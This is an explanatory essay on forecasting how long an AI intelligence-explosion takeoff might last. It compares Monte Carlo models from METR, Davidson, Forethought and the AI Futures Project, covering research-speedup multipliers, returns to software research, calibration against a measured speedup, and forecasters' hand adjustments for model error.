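2. Calculate the average logarithm of takeoff length in each group.
3. Divide the variance of those 20 averages by the variance across all runs.

The result is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value. JCGM includes an annex on "uncertainty budgets", the measurement scientist's term for a table of such contributions. Here is a budget for the earlier example with independent errors, where all four multipliers are equally uncertain and the human-only times are fixed:

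| Multiplier | Share of the variance in takeoff length |
|---|---|
| SC (5) | 28% |
| SAR (25) | 55% |
| SIAR (250) | 16% |
| ASI (2,000) | 1% |

The SAR's multiplier matters most because it affects the end of one step and the start of the next. The multiplier for superintelligence barely matters because it affects only the end of the shortest step, so research into whether it should be 500 or 10,000 would hardly improve the forecast date.

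When inputs are correlated, their shares of the variance overlap and no longer have a clear meaning, so it is best to treat a correlated group as a single input. If superintelligence never arrives in some runs, takeoff length has no defined variance to split, but the same procedure works for a yes-or-no result, such as whether superintelligence arrives within a year.

### METR's eight-parameter model

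METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, samples eight parameters independently, each from its own triangular distribution. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters.

The main quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does those tasks so fast that they never cause delays, and that people spend all their time on the rest. The effective amount of human labour therefore rises by a factor of

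1 / (1 − f)

If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can put 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labour into each remaining task. This factor is 2 when *f* is 50% and 100 when *f* is 99%. Kwa put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a factor of 1.33 to 2.

This factor is a speedup in labour, and the progress multiplier is much smaller. In Kwa's equations, research output depends on labour raised to a power, α, which his ranges place between about 0.1 and 0.35. With the same computing power, 100 times the labour therefore makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. So at 99% automation, the model's progress multiplier is at most about 5, the value AI 2027 assigned to a superhuman coder.

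Kwa samples the inputs that produce that multiplier rather than the multiplier itself, so it always starts above 1 and rises with *f*. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

He tested each parameter by setting it to a series of values while sampling the others as usual. Two had large effects:

- **The speed of automation.** For *f* to rise from 50% to 73%, effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67. The uncertainty compounds on the way to 99%, which takes growth of about 1,000 times at one end of the range and 240 million times at the other.
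- **Diminishing returns.** Each tenfold improvement in software makes further improvement between 2 and 10 times harder.

The other parameters had only modest effects. Kwa found that even the relative importance of labour and computing power did not matter much, because both grow quickly in his model and either can drive progress.

The median date moves to 2036 only if the first of these factors is above 37. Diminishing returns near the top of their range delay it only to 2034. Kwa concludes that both would have to be unfavourable for 99% automation to come after 2036. His model draws the two independently, so that combination is rare. If research that is hard to automate also tends to have steep diminishing returns, late dates are more likely than in his model.

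Kwa presents his model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how long takeoff lasts. The model groups choosing experiments with coding, without a separate measure of research taste, and AI never automates every task in it. After the SAR milestone, AI with far better taste than any human could make each experiment much more useful. This is the main source of acceleration in the later stages of the AI Futures Model. Kwa writes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research many times more efficient.

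## Models that produce the speedup inside the simulation

Some larger models go further than Kwa's in calculating the multiplier instead of sampling it. Each run tracks the AI's capability, calculates how fast research would go with that AI, and uses the resulting research progress to update the AI's capability. The forecaster chooses more basic inputs, such as how quickly good ideas run out, and her uncertainty about them makes the multiplier uncertain too.

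Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2023. It estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the work of improving chips and algorithms, and the median time between the two levels is three years.

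The dates from Davidson's model depend heavily on its inputs. The AI Futures Project reports that the model first predicted artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost anything a person can, in 2040, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the date as 2043. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With the newer data, his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

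### Forethought's doubling-time rule

Forethought's 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, begins when AI has fully automated AI research, and it holds computing power fixed. Software starts out improving 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024. Better software then supplies more AI labour, which improves the software further.

Davidson and Houlden count a software improvement as a doubling if it helps as much as being able to run twice as many copies of the company's AI on the same chips. They assume that a doubling recently took three months. Each doubling gives the company twice as much AI labour, which in the median case makes research 23% faster. It also uses up the easiest improvements, which on its own would make the next doubling take 19% longer. Together, these effects make software improve about 3.5% faster than it did one doubling earlier.

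In AI 2027's terms, the 23% is growth in the progress multiplier, and the 19% belongs to the human-only time. The simulation generates both as it goes along, using this rule:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here *p* is the number of times the pace of research doubles when AI labour doubles. The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each software doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, but takes longer if *r* is below 1, so the explosion fades.

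Software cannot improve forever, so *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of what software can do. Progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way to those limits if *r* starts at 1.2, and 72% of the way if it starts at 3.6.

Each run draws four parameters:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
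| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from extra labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits is uniform, so every value in the range is equally likely. The other three distributions are log-uniform.

### What the returns parameter does

Davidson and Houlden started their estimate of *r* from the history of computer vision. The research group Epoch AI had found that training efficiency in that field doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted the figure five times:

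| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns will have fallen further by the time AI automates research | 1.2 |

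If the final estimate is more than 20% too high, progress slows instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden allow for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction, which implies about a 58% chance that progress accelerates at first.

The table below shows how *r* affects the time needed for a given amount of progress. It uses Davidson and Houlden's rule with an initial speedup of 8 and a *p* of 0.3, and leaves out the limits of software for simplicity. They assume that growth in computing power normally supplies half of AI progress, so matching a normal year of AI progress with software alone takes two years' worth of software progress, or eight doublings.

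| *r* | Change in each doubling time | Time for 1.5 years of AI progress | Time for 3 years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 11 months | 5.6 years |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 3.7 months | 6.2 months |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 2.5 months | 3.1 months |

Doubling the initial speedup would halve every time in this table, so raising it from 2 to 32 would cut the time for any amount of progress by a factor of 16. The effect of *r* grows with the amount of progress. In the slowest row, the first 1.5 years of progress take about four times as long as in the fastest, and three years of progress take 22 times as long. The initial speedup therefore matters most in the first few months, and *r* matters more for how far the explosion goes.

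In the full simulation, Forethought finds a 57% chance that software alone produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance that it produces at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are 41% and 12%. So most runs that produce at least three years of progress within one year do so within four months. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

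They also ran a version that starts with today's AI and builds up to full automation over five years. More easy improvements remain at this earlier starting point, so they raised the median *r* to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits to 14 years. The chance of fitting three years into one barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of fitting in ten rose from 18% to 32%.

Even in a model like this, the forecaster has to decide which parameters to draw independently. Davidson and Houlden chose *p* and *r*. In their equations, new ideas get harder to find at a rate of *p*/*r*, so ideas run out faster in runs with a high *p*. If *p* is 0.6 and *r* is 1.2, software speeds up by 7% with each doubling. With the same *p*, but with ideas running out at only the median rate, it would speed up by 27%.

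The argument for these models is that the best evidence is about *r*. Researchers can observe how much software improved as the workforce grew. If extra labour was more useful than people thought, research must also have become harder more quickly, or software would have improved more than it did. The speedup and the difficulty of research are therefore positively correlated in these models, but not in models with a fixed multiplier, and this correlation narrows the range of outcomes.

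### How the AI Futures Model calculates its speedup

The AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's two forecasting models with a single one in December 2025. The AI Futures Model covers the whole period from the present to superintelligence, including growth in computing power. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is.
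2. The model combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour.
3. Coding labour and computing power determine how quickly the company can run experiments. Since each is a poor substitute for the other, a shortage of chips increasingly limits what extra coders can achieve.
4. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
5. The company's research makes its software more efficient, though ideas get harder to find. More efficient software and more training compute raise effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

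Steps 2 to 4 produce both the progress multiplier and the combination of skills that an AI has at any given time. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI would make coding about ten times as fast in May 2030, when its research taste would match that of the median researcher at an AI company. He had not set that combination directly, and used it to check whether the model's behaviour was plausible.

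Calculating the speedup this way also made it smaller in the years before full coding automation. At median settings, the new model predicts that the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive in December 2031, about five years later than one of the AI 2027 timelines models did. About two of those years come from AI speeding up research less before the SC arrives, partly because the project fixed the old model's errors in modeling diminishing returns and the multiplier's growth. Another year comes from treating computing power for experiments as a separate input.

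A more detailed model can still depend heavily on one number. AI agents can complete longer coding tasks every year, and the December model extrapolates this trend to predict when AI will automate coding. In his METR note, Kwa points out that the parameter controlling whether the trend accelerates can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating trend with a plain exponential one, the AC arrived five years later, in 2034.

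### When research taste feeds on itself

Once AI has automated coding, adding more coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model therefore come from research taste. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment. This improves the software, which gives the next AI better taste.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on two rates. When software becomes 1% more efficient, AI's research taste, measured by the value of the experiments it chooses, improves by *m*%, and the next improvement becomes β% harder to find. If *m* is greater than β, the gain in taste outweighs the added difficulty, and progress accelerates without any extra coding or computing power. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

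To see how strongly progress accelerates or slows, consider how long it takes for the speedup from AI to double. This requires software to become 2^(1/m) times more efficient. By then, research is twice as fast but the next improvements are 2^(β/m) times harder. The next doubling of the speedup therefore takes *b* times as long as the last one, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The project's median values are 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for β, which make *b* about 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone does not cause an explosion in the median case. *b* cannot fall below 0.5, because doubling research speed can at most halve the time to the next doubling, even if ideas never get harder to find.

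Six doublings multiply the speedup by 64. If the first doubling takes two months, all six take about 20 months when *b* is 1.2, six months when *b* is 0.7 (roughly the value in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast), and four months when *b* is 0.5.

Forethought's *r* can be converted to the same scale, because its rule implies that b = 2^(1/r − 1). The Forethought figures here are calculated from its starting range for *r*:

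| Model | Median *b* | Chance that doublings get faster | Chance that *b* is below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | about 0.7 | – | – |
| Forethought | 0.89 | 58% | 25% |
| AI Futures Model | 1.2 | 38% | 17% |

These models differ on whether the typical explosion speeds up or slows down, but both of the newer ones assign substantial probability to each outcome. In the AI Futures Model, 17% of runs, or about one in six, are at least as aggressive as AI 2027's median settings.

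The AI Futures Project calculates *b* from three estimates: how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from the second estimate, which the project based on how long AI has taken to move through the human range on other skills. Nobody had tracked research taste itself for long, and it may not improve the way those skills did. The project prefers its approach to Forethought's, which converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers, because it expects better taste to drive most of any intelligence explosion.

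With Lifland's settings, the December model gives a 26% chance of getting from the AC to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. His personal forecast is faster than the model's. In 38% of runs, getting from the SC, a later milestone, to superintelligence takes no longer than in AI 2027's median forecast. The median run is slower than that forecast, but still faster than a *b* of 1.2 would suggest, because computing power keeps growing and better coding continues to help a little.

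### Why adding a process can narrow the forecast

The AI Futures Model assigns less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than AI 2027's forecast does, even though the model allows for uncertainty in the multipliers. The project attributes this difference mainly to growth in computing power, based on only a brief investigation.

Growth in computing power shortens the slowest runs the most. In the AI 2027 forecast, the last step before superintelligence could take about 1,700 years at the 90th percentile because the forecast included no growth in computing power. If such growth made research 25% faster every year, those 1,700 years of work would take 27 years, because research would be hundreds of times faster by the end. A six-year step would take a little under four years. A two-month step would still take two months, because hardware hardly changes in that time.

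If a research speedup multiplier is independent of the other inputs, uncertainty about it widens a forecast's range in both directions. Growth in computing power narrows the range only at the slow end, because it keeps simulation runs going that would otherwise stall. AI 2027's forecast used fixed multipliers, which made its range too narrow, and left out growth in computing power, which made the range too wide. For the slowest takeoffs, the missing hardware growth mattered far more than the fixed multipliers.

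The project's new estimate of how quickly research taste improves better explains why very fast takeoffs became less likely, because fewer runs have a strong feedback loop under that estimate. The project's other explanation, growth in computing power, cannot account for this change, since more computing power can only speed research up.

The model still leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips. It also leaves out how AI could speed up the rest of the economy, including the construction of data centres and power plants. The project therefore thinks its model gives too low a probability of takeoff within ten years. Adding these processes would shorten the slow tail again.

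### Early arrival and fast takeoff

In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the SC always arrives in March 2027, so its arrival date cannot affect what happens next. In the AI Futures Model, each run produces both the SC's arrival date and what happens next. Among runs where the SC arrives in 2027, 35% have a *b* below AI 2027's, compared with 17% of all runs.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons. First, some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the SC arrives. For example, if research is less limited by computing power, AI labour helps more at both stages. Second, the project deliberately correlated the parameters for how quickly AI's coding ability and research taste improve.

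This link spreads out the arrival dates for superintelligence. Suppose full coding automation is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, and takeoff is equally likely to last one year or five:

| Relationship | Possible dates for superintelligence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 2029, 2033, 2035 or 2039 | 3.6 years |
| Early start goes with fast takeoff | 2029 or 2039 | 5 years |
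| Early start goes with slow takeoff | 2033 or 2035 | 1 year |

The start dates and takeoff lengths have the same probabilities in every row. When early starts go with fast takeoffs and late starts with slow ones, the middle arrival dates disappear, leaving only early and late ones. A real correlation would be weaker than this, but it would also widen the spread of arrival dates.

Kokotajlo is unsure of this link, partly because so much computing power would have accumulated before a late start. He adds that the first methods to work might use it very inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. If takeoff is extremely fast after a late start, the dates for superintelligence are closer together.

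The correlation between takeoff length and start date matters most to forecasters who are fairly confident about when takeoff will start. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues. Takeoff could easily take one to three years, so the correlation makes a noticeable difference to a range that narrow. Lifland's interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the late end of his superintelligence forecast depends mostly on when coding automation arrives, whatever the correlation.

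An earlier forecast for coding automation does not always imply a faster takeoff. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of coding tasks AI could do was growing faster than he had thought, which in the model also indicates faster progress in research taste. Another was that he lowered the task length required of an AC from three years of human work to one. This second change brings the milestone closer but is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI would improve after reaching it.

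### Time to train new models

In the December version of the model, AI benefited from better software immediately. In reality, a company has to train a new AI before it can use most improvements. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating these training runs, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Training time is a bigger obstacle in the fastest takeoffs, because a delay of a few weeks matters much more in a takeoff lasting two months than in one lasting five years.

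Forethought had tested a simpler version of this idea a year earlier and found almost no effect. In that version, training time has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, and each halving uses up one doubling of software. In a typical accelerating run, the pace would then double after every six doublings of software instead of every five. The chance of three years of progress within one year stayed at about 57%.

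There are two likely reasons for the small effect. Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time when they estimated the initial speedup. Their version also lets training runs get longer again when progress slows, which softens the slowdown as well as the acceleration. Whether accounting for training time makes a forecast slower therefore depends on what the other estimates already include.

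The August update also changed some estimates of research taste, which pushed takeoff in the other direction. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations of human researchers' ability per year of progress at the 2025 pace. He also raised his estimate of how much more valuable the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's, from 3.7 times to 4. Kokotajlo's estimates were 3 and 4, respectively.

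These differences are small, but they fall close to the threshold. If *m* is proportional to both the rate at which taste improves and the logarithm of the best researcher's advantage, and Lifland's earlier estimates correspond to a *b* of 1.2, then his new estimates would lower *b* to about 1.07 and Kokotajlo's would lower it to about 0.9. On this rough calculation, research taste alone would produce an accelerating takeoff at Kokotajlo's median settings but not at Lifland's.

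The update also reduced the model's dependence on the trend in task length. Forecasters can now set the model using their estimates of how much AI speeds up coding today and how quickly that speedup is growing, or using AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates for the AC, although they share most of the model.

### Testing the model against a measured speedup

A model that calculates the speedup at every date can be checked against measurements long before takeoff. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic for this purpose. From METR's figures of a doubled pace, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, they concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (This is close to 2^0.8, which counts the 80% on a logarithmic scale.)

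Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then updated the Monte Carlo forecast by keeping only the runs that matched the measurement and recalculating the percentiles. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo had forecast a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

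Forecasters can also require runs to match speedups on more than one date. When Lifland and colleagues kept only runs that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR arrived later. Many of the runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies.

One weakness of this method is that the measurement is uncertain. With the same 80% share, the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 and 2.4. Keeping only runs very close to 1.7 would repeat the mistake of treating an uncertain speedup as known.

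The remaining runs may also have matched the speedup for the wrong reasons. If the model missed the speedup because its parameters were wrong, the surviving runs are a good guide. If it left out something important, they may have reached 1.7 only by combining extreme values of other parameters, which would distort the rest of each run. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations but could not settle on one. Several simpler extrapolations put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028, later than the filtered model did.

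Matching the runs to today's speedup also reveals little about the last part of takeoff. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, would arrive before 2028. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that this step requires data from other fields, which faster AI research may not supply. METR measured only the automation of AI research, so its findings cannot settle that argument. Tadepalli also thinks that growth in computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the runs should match a speedup below 1.7.

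*AI Takeoff* (2026), by ronbodkin, presents a variant of the model that splits research taste into two skills. The first is finding ideas that still work at larger scale, which AI can learn from clear feedback. The second is choosing measures that reflect what people want from the AI, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's result. If the second improves by only 0.5, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

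## Uncertainty that sampling the inputs does not capture

The AI Futures Model has no input for the second research-taste skill in ronbodkin's variant, so sampling the model's inputs more widely could not have revealed that source of delay.

A forecast can be wrong because an input has the wrong value, such as a multiplier of 25 when the true value is 8, or because its equations misdescribe how research works or leave something out. A Monte Carlo simulation deals only with the first kind of error. Every run uses the same equations, so a flaw in them affects all 10,000 runs, and adding more runs does not correct it.

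Forecasters can turn some uncertainty about a model's form into an input. Lifland did this in the AI 2027 timelines simulation by letting each run follow one of three growth trends. But this covers only the alternatives that someone has thought of, and past data may not distinguish between them. In his June 2025 critique, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data on the length of coding tasks that AI can do. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted the data about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached tasks of infinite length, while the other reached tasks that take a person a few months. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many different lines fit the past data.

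### How large the errors have been

The forecasters publicly corrected the AI 2027 timelines model, which gives some idea of how large errors in a model's form can be. Besides titotal, Peter Johnson found several faults in it. Lifland told AXRP that Johnson had raised his points first but hadn't written a long post about them.

Correcting these faults, and a few smaller ones the forecasters found themselves, moved one version's median date for the superhuman coder (SC) from August 2027 to November 2029. Measured from the model's release in April 2025, the median wait almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. The error in how the multiplier grew accounts for nine months of the increase. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

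In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model altogether, which moved its median for full coding automation back by three to five years. The lower figure applies if the old model assumes that the length of coding tasks grows exponentially, and the higher one if it assumes faster growth. The project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
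| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | about 2 years | Form |
| Computing power for experiments becomes a separate input | about 1 year | Form |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year | Input |
| Other estimates change, mostly for the trend in task length | about 1 year | Input |

According to the rough classification in the last column, three of the five years come from changes in the model's form. Only 0.6 years come from measured progress on coding tasks being slower than the old model predicted. The new model also gives just a 9% chance that the SC arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50%, by definition, in the old model.

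These revisions suggest how much an error in the form of the equations might widen a takeoff forecast. If one standard deviation of that error is a factor of two, it adds a σ of 0.69, a little less than the 0.8 used earlier for a shared error in the multipliers. For the step from SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), sampling the multipliers raised the spread ratio from 6.7 to 8.5, and including the error in the equations as well would raise it to about 16. For the next step, where the human-only time is much more uncertain, the ratio would rise from 263 to about 345. Uncertainty about the equations could therefore widen the forecast for the first step more than uncertainty about the multipliers does.

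The factor of two is weak evidence about takeoff because it comes from a single model of when coding automation arrives. The true figure for takeoff may well be larger. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the new model less on takeoff than on timelines, because so few people had studied an intelligence explosion. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the value of any input.

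Other forecasters have also made large errors, including in inputs. Kokotajlo gives the example of Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, whose median estimate of the computing power needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Kokotajlo considered this far too high.

New data can also quickly move a forecast earlier. In early 2026, three months after releasing the new model, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their median timelines for the Automated Coder (AC) by about a year and a half. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. He had lowered his estimate of the doubling time of the task-length trend from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo had lowered his to 4.

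The forecasters were still correcting the new model's structure in August 2026. Until then, the model had assumed that AI contributed nothing to the current pace of progress. This assumption was harmless when AI helped very little, but it made the predicted arrival of the AC too early as AI's contribution grew.

### Two objections to the published ranges

AI 2027's published ranges were wide, but titotal argued that they still severely understated the uncertainty. The forecasters accepted this "to some extent" and said they also had uncertainty from outside the model.

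Steve Newman reached a similar conclusion from the forecast's structure. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he pointed out that most of the forecast's guesses form a chain, and that the forecasters often could not estimate the same quantity in more than one way. He therefore had much less confidence in the final date than in any single guess.

A simulation already does part of what Newman asks. Suppose a forecast multiplies three guesses, each with an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the true value. If the errors are independent, the product has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 3.3 of its true value. A simulation that draws all three guesses at random produces this wider range automatically.

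The rest of Newman's point is about whether the model has the right steps. If a forecast depends on five assumptions about the model's form, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. The simulation's percentiles apply to that 59% of cases. In the other 41%, the arrival date might be earlier, later or much the same.

Newman later withdrew his argument that Amdahl's law would limit the multipliers, but he still had "a fair amount of model uncertainty", especially about very large speedups, as he said in the comments on his follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He suspected that improving AI involves important work besides thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data, and that some of it may need experts from other fields. He knew of no complete public list of this work, so it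 is hard to tell what the forecast leaves out.

According to titotal, people should not base major decisions on a model with neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good record against real data. He recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the recommendation but thought it was hard to apply without numbers. Two people who are both extremely uncertain should make very different plans if one gives artificial general intelligence an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years and the other gives some weight to AI researchers who expect it within a few years.

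Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to attend law school, which costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career. A student might estimate a 10% chance that AI makes the degree a mistake and decide to go anyway. A student who dismisses the question as too speculative is effectively assuming the chance is close to zero. Lifland and his colleagues think the alternative to modeling is "vibes", and that combining a model with intuition is better than relying on intuition alone.

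Their stronger argument is that other people can correct an explicit model. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding faults, which they could do because the code was public. Nobody could have found a nine-month error in an unexplained hunch. This is a good reason to publish a model, but it does not settle how wide the model's range should be.

### Adjusting the results by hand

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project do not treat the model's output as their final forecast. Each of them adjusts it for things the model leaves out. Lifland made these changes in December 2025:

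| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the AC | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for the AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of AC to superintelligence within 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of AC to superintelligence within 3 years | 43% | 60% |

His 10th percentile for the AC was 2027.5, so his 80% interval covered more than 57 years. He moved the AC later mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. This kind of adjustment had worked before. In April 2025, his median for the SC was 2030, while the model's was December 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

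Lifland's changes, by contrast, shortened the forecast takeoff. He allowed for AI's help with chipmaking and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. He also thought that companies with plenty of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need less computing power. His changes raised the probability of a takeoff lasting one to three years from 17% to 30%, and cut the probability of a longer one from 57% to 40%. His forecast still has a long tail. He told AXRP that his median time from AC to superintelligence was two years and his 80th percentile was ten years or a little more.

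In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of events "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, published more mechanical adjustments. The model gave him a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. One of his concerns was that AI might become technically skilled faster than it became trustworthy or good at judging what is true, which would limit how much work a company could hand over.

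Halstead then changed the time from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in each run:

- **A maximum length.** Each run had an equal chance of a limit of two years, five years, ten years or no limit at all. This stands in for faster production of computing power, which he thought would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.
- **A minimum length.** A quarter of runs had to last at least six months. This allows for unknown delays that an idealized model would miss. The time needed to train new models had been one such delay until the project added it.

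These rules halve the probability of a takeoff longer than five years, because a takeoff can last that long only if its limit is ten years or it has no limit. They reduce the probability of a takeoff longer than ten years by three quarters, and the probability of one shorter than six months by one quarter.

For example, suppose a lognormal forecast of takeoff length has a median of two years and an 80% interval of 4 months to 12 years. Halstead's rules don't change the median, but they narrow the interval to about 5 months to 6.5 years, which reduces the spread ratio from 36 to about 15.

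His adjustment to the AC forecast has the opposite effect. The model's 90th percentile for the AC is around January 2035, but that date is the 80th percentile in his forecast. A lognormal fitted to his two probabilities, with time measured from August 2026, puts his 90th percentile at about 2043.

Both adjustments affect the date of TED-AI, and they partly cancel at the late end of its distribution. If the AC arrives in 2029 and takeoff would have lasted 30 years, a two-year limit on takeoff moves TED-AI from 2059 to 2031. But no such limit can make TED-AI arrive before the AC, and Halstead gives a 20% chance that the AC arrives after January 2035. Allowing for unknown problems can therefore make a forecaster more certain about how long takeoff will last but less certain about when it will start.

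Hand adjustments also require forecasters to agree on what they are forecasting. Until August 2026, some at the project assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while the project's supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. The forecasters then decided to assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so their ranges since then leave out the chance that governments or companies choose to go slower.

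### When three methods agree

The model's three methods for estimating when the AC will arrive, based on task length, coding speedup and revenue, gave similar answers in August 2026. Kokotajlo was struck by this agreement and made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. The AI Futures Project called the agreement somewhat encouraging.

If the three methods were independent, equally uncertain and equally reliable, averaging them would cut σ by 42%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut σ by only 7%.

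A high correlation is likely, because the methods differ only in how they set the level of capability an AC needs. They share the rest of the model, including its estimates of future computing power and of how AI speeds up research. If one of those estimates is wrong, all three dates move in the same direction and still agree.

The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods, often by adjusting the data. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year. At that rate, the next tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. For coding, Anthropic's staff surveys implied that the speedup minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement. In his simple version of the method, this change moves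 the AC from late 2027 to spring 2028.

Each choice is reasonable, but together they allow a forecaster to steer the methods towards a date he already believes. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have done this unconsciously. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple coding method's results before setting his inputs for it.

Kokotajlo also compared real events with the AI 2027 story, in which coding automation arrives at the start of 2027. He estimated that reality was moving at about 75% of the story's pace, which would put the AC in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This check uses more outside evidence than the other methods, since it compares predictions made in 2025 with later events. It still assumes the rest of the story is right apart from its pace, and the result depends on which measures are averaged.

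Forecasters still disagree even though the methods agree. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and much the same evidence, yet in August 2026 Lifland's 90th percentile for the AC was about 40 years later than Kokotajlo's. A reader of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that the two men's predictions for TED-AI were not converging either, and Lifland replied that he found this "somewhat concerning".
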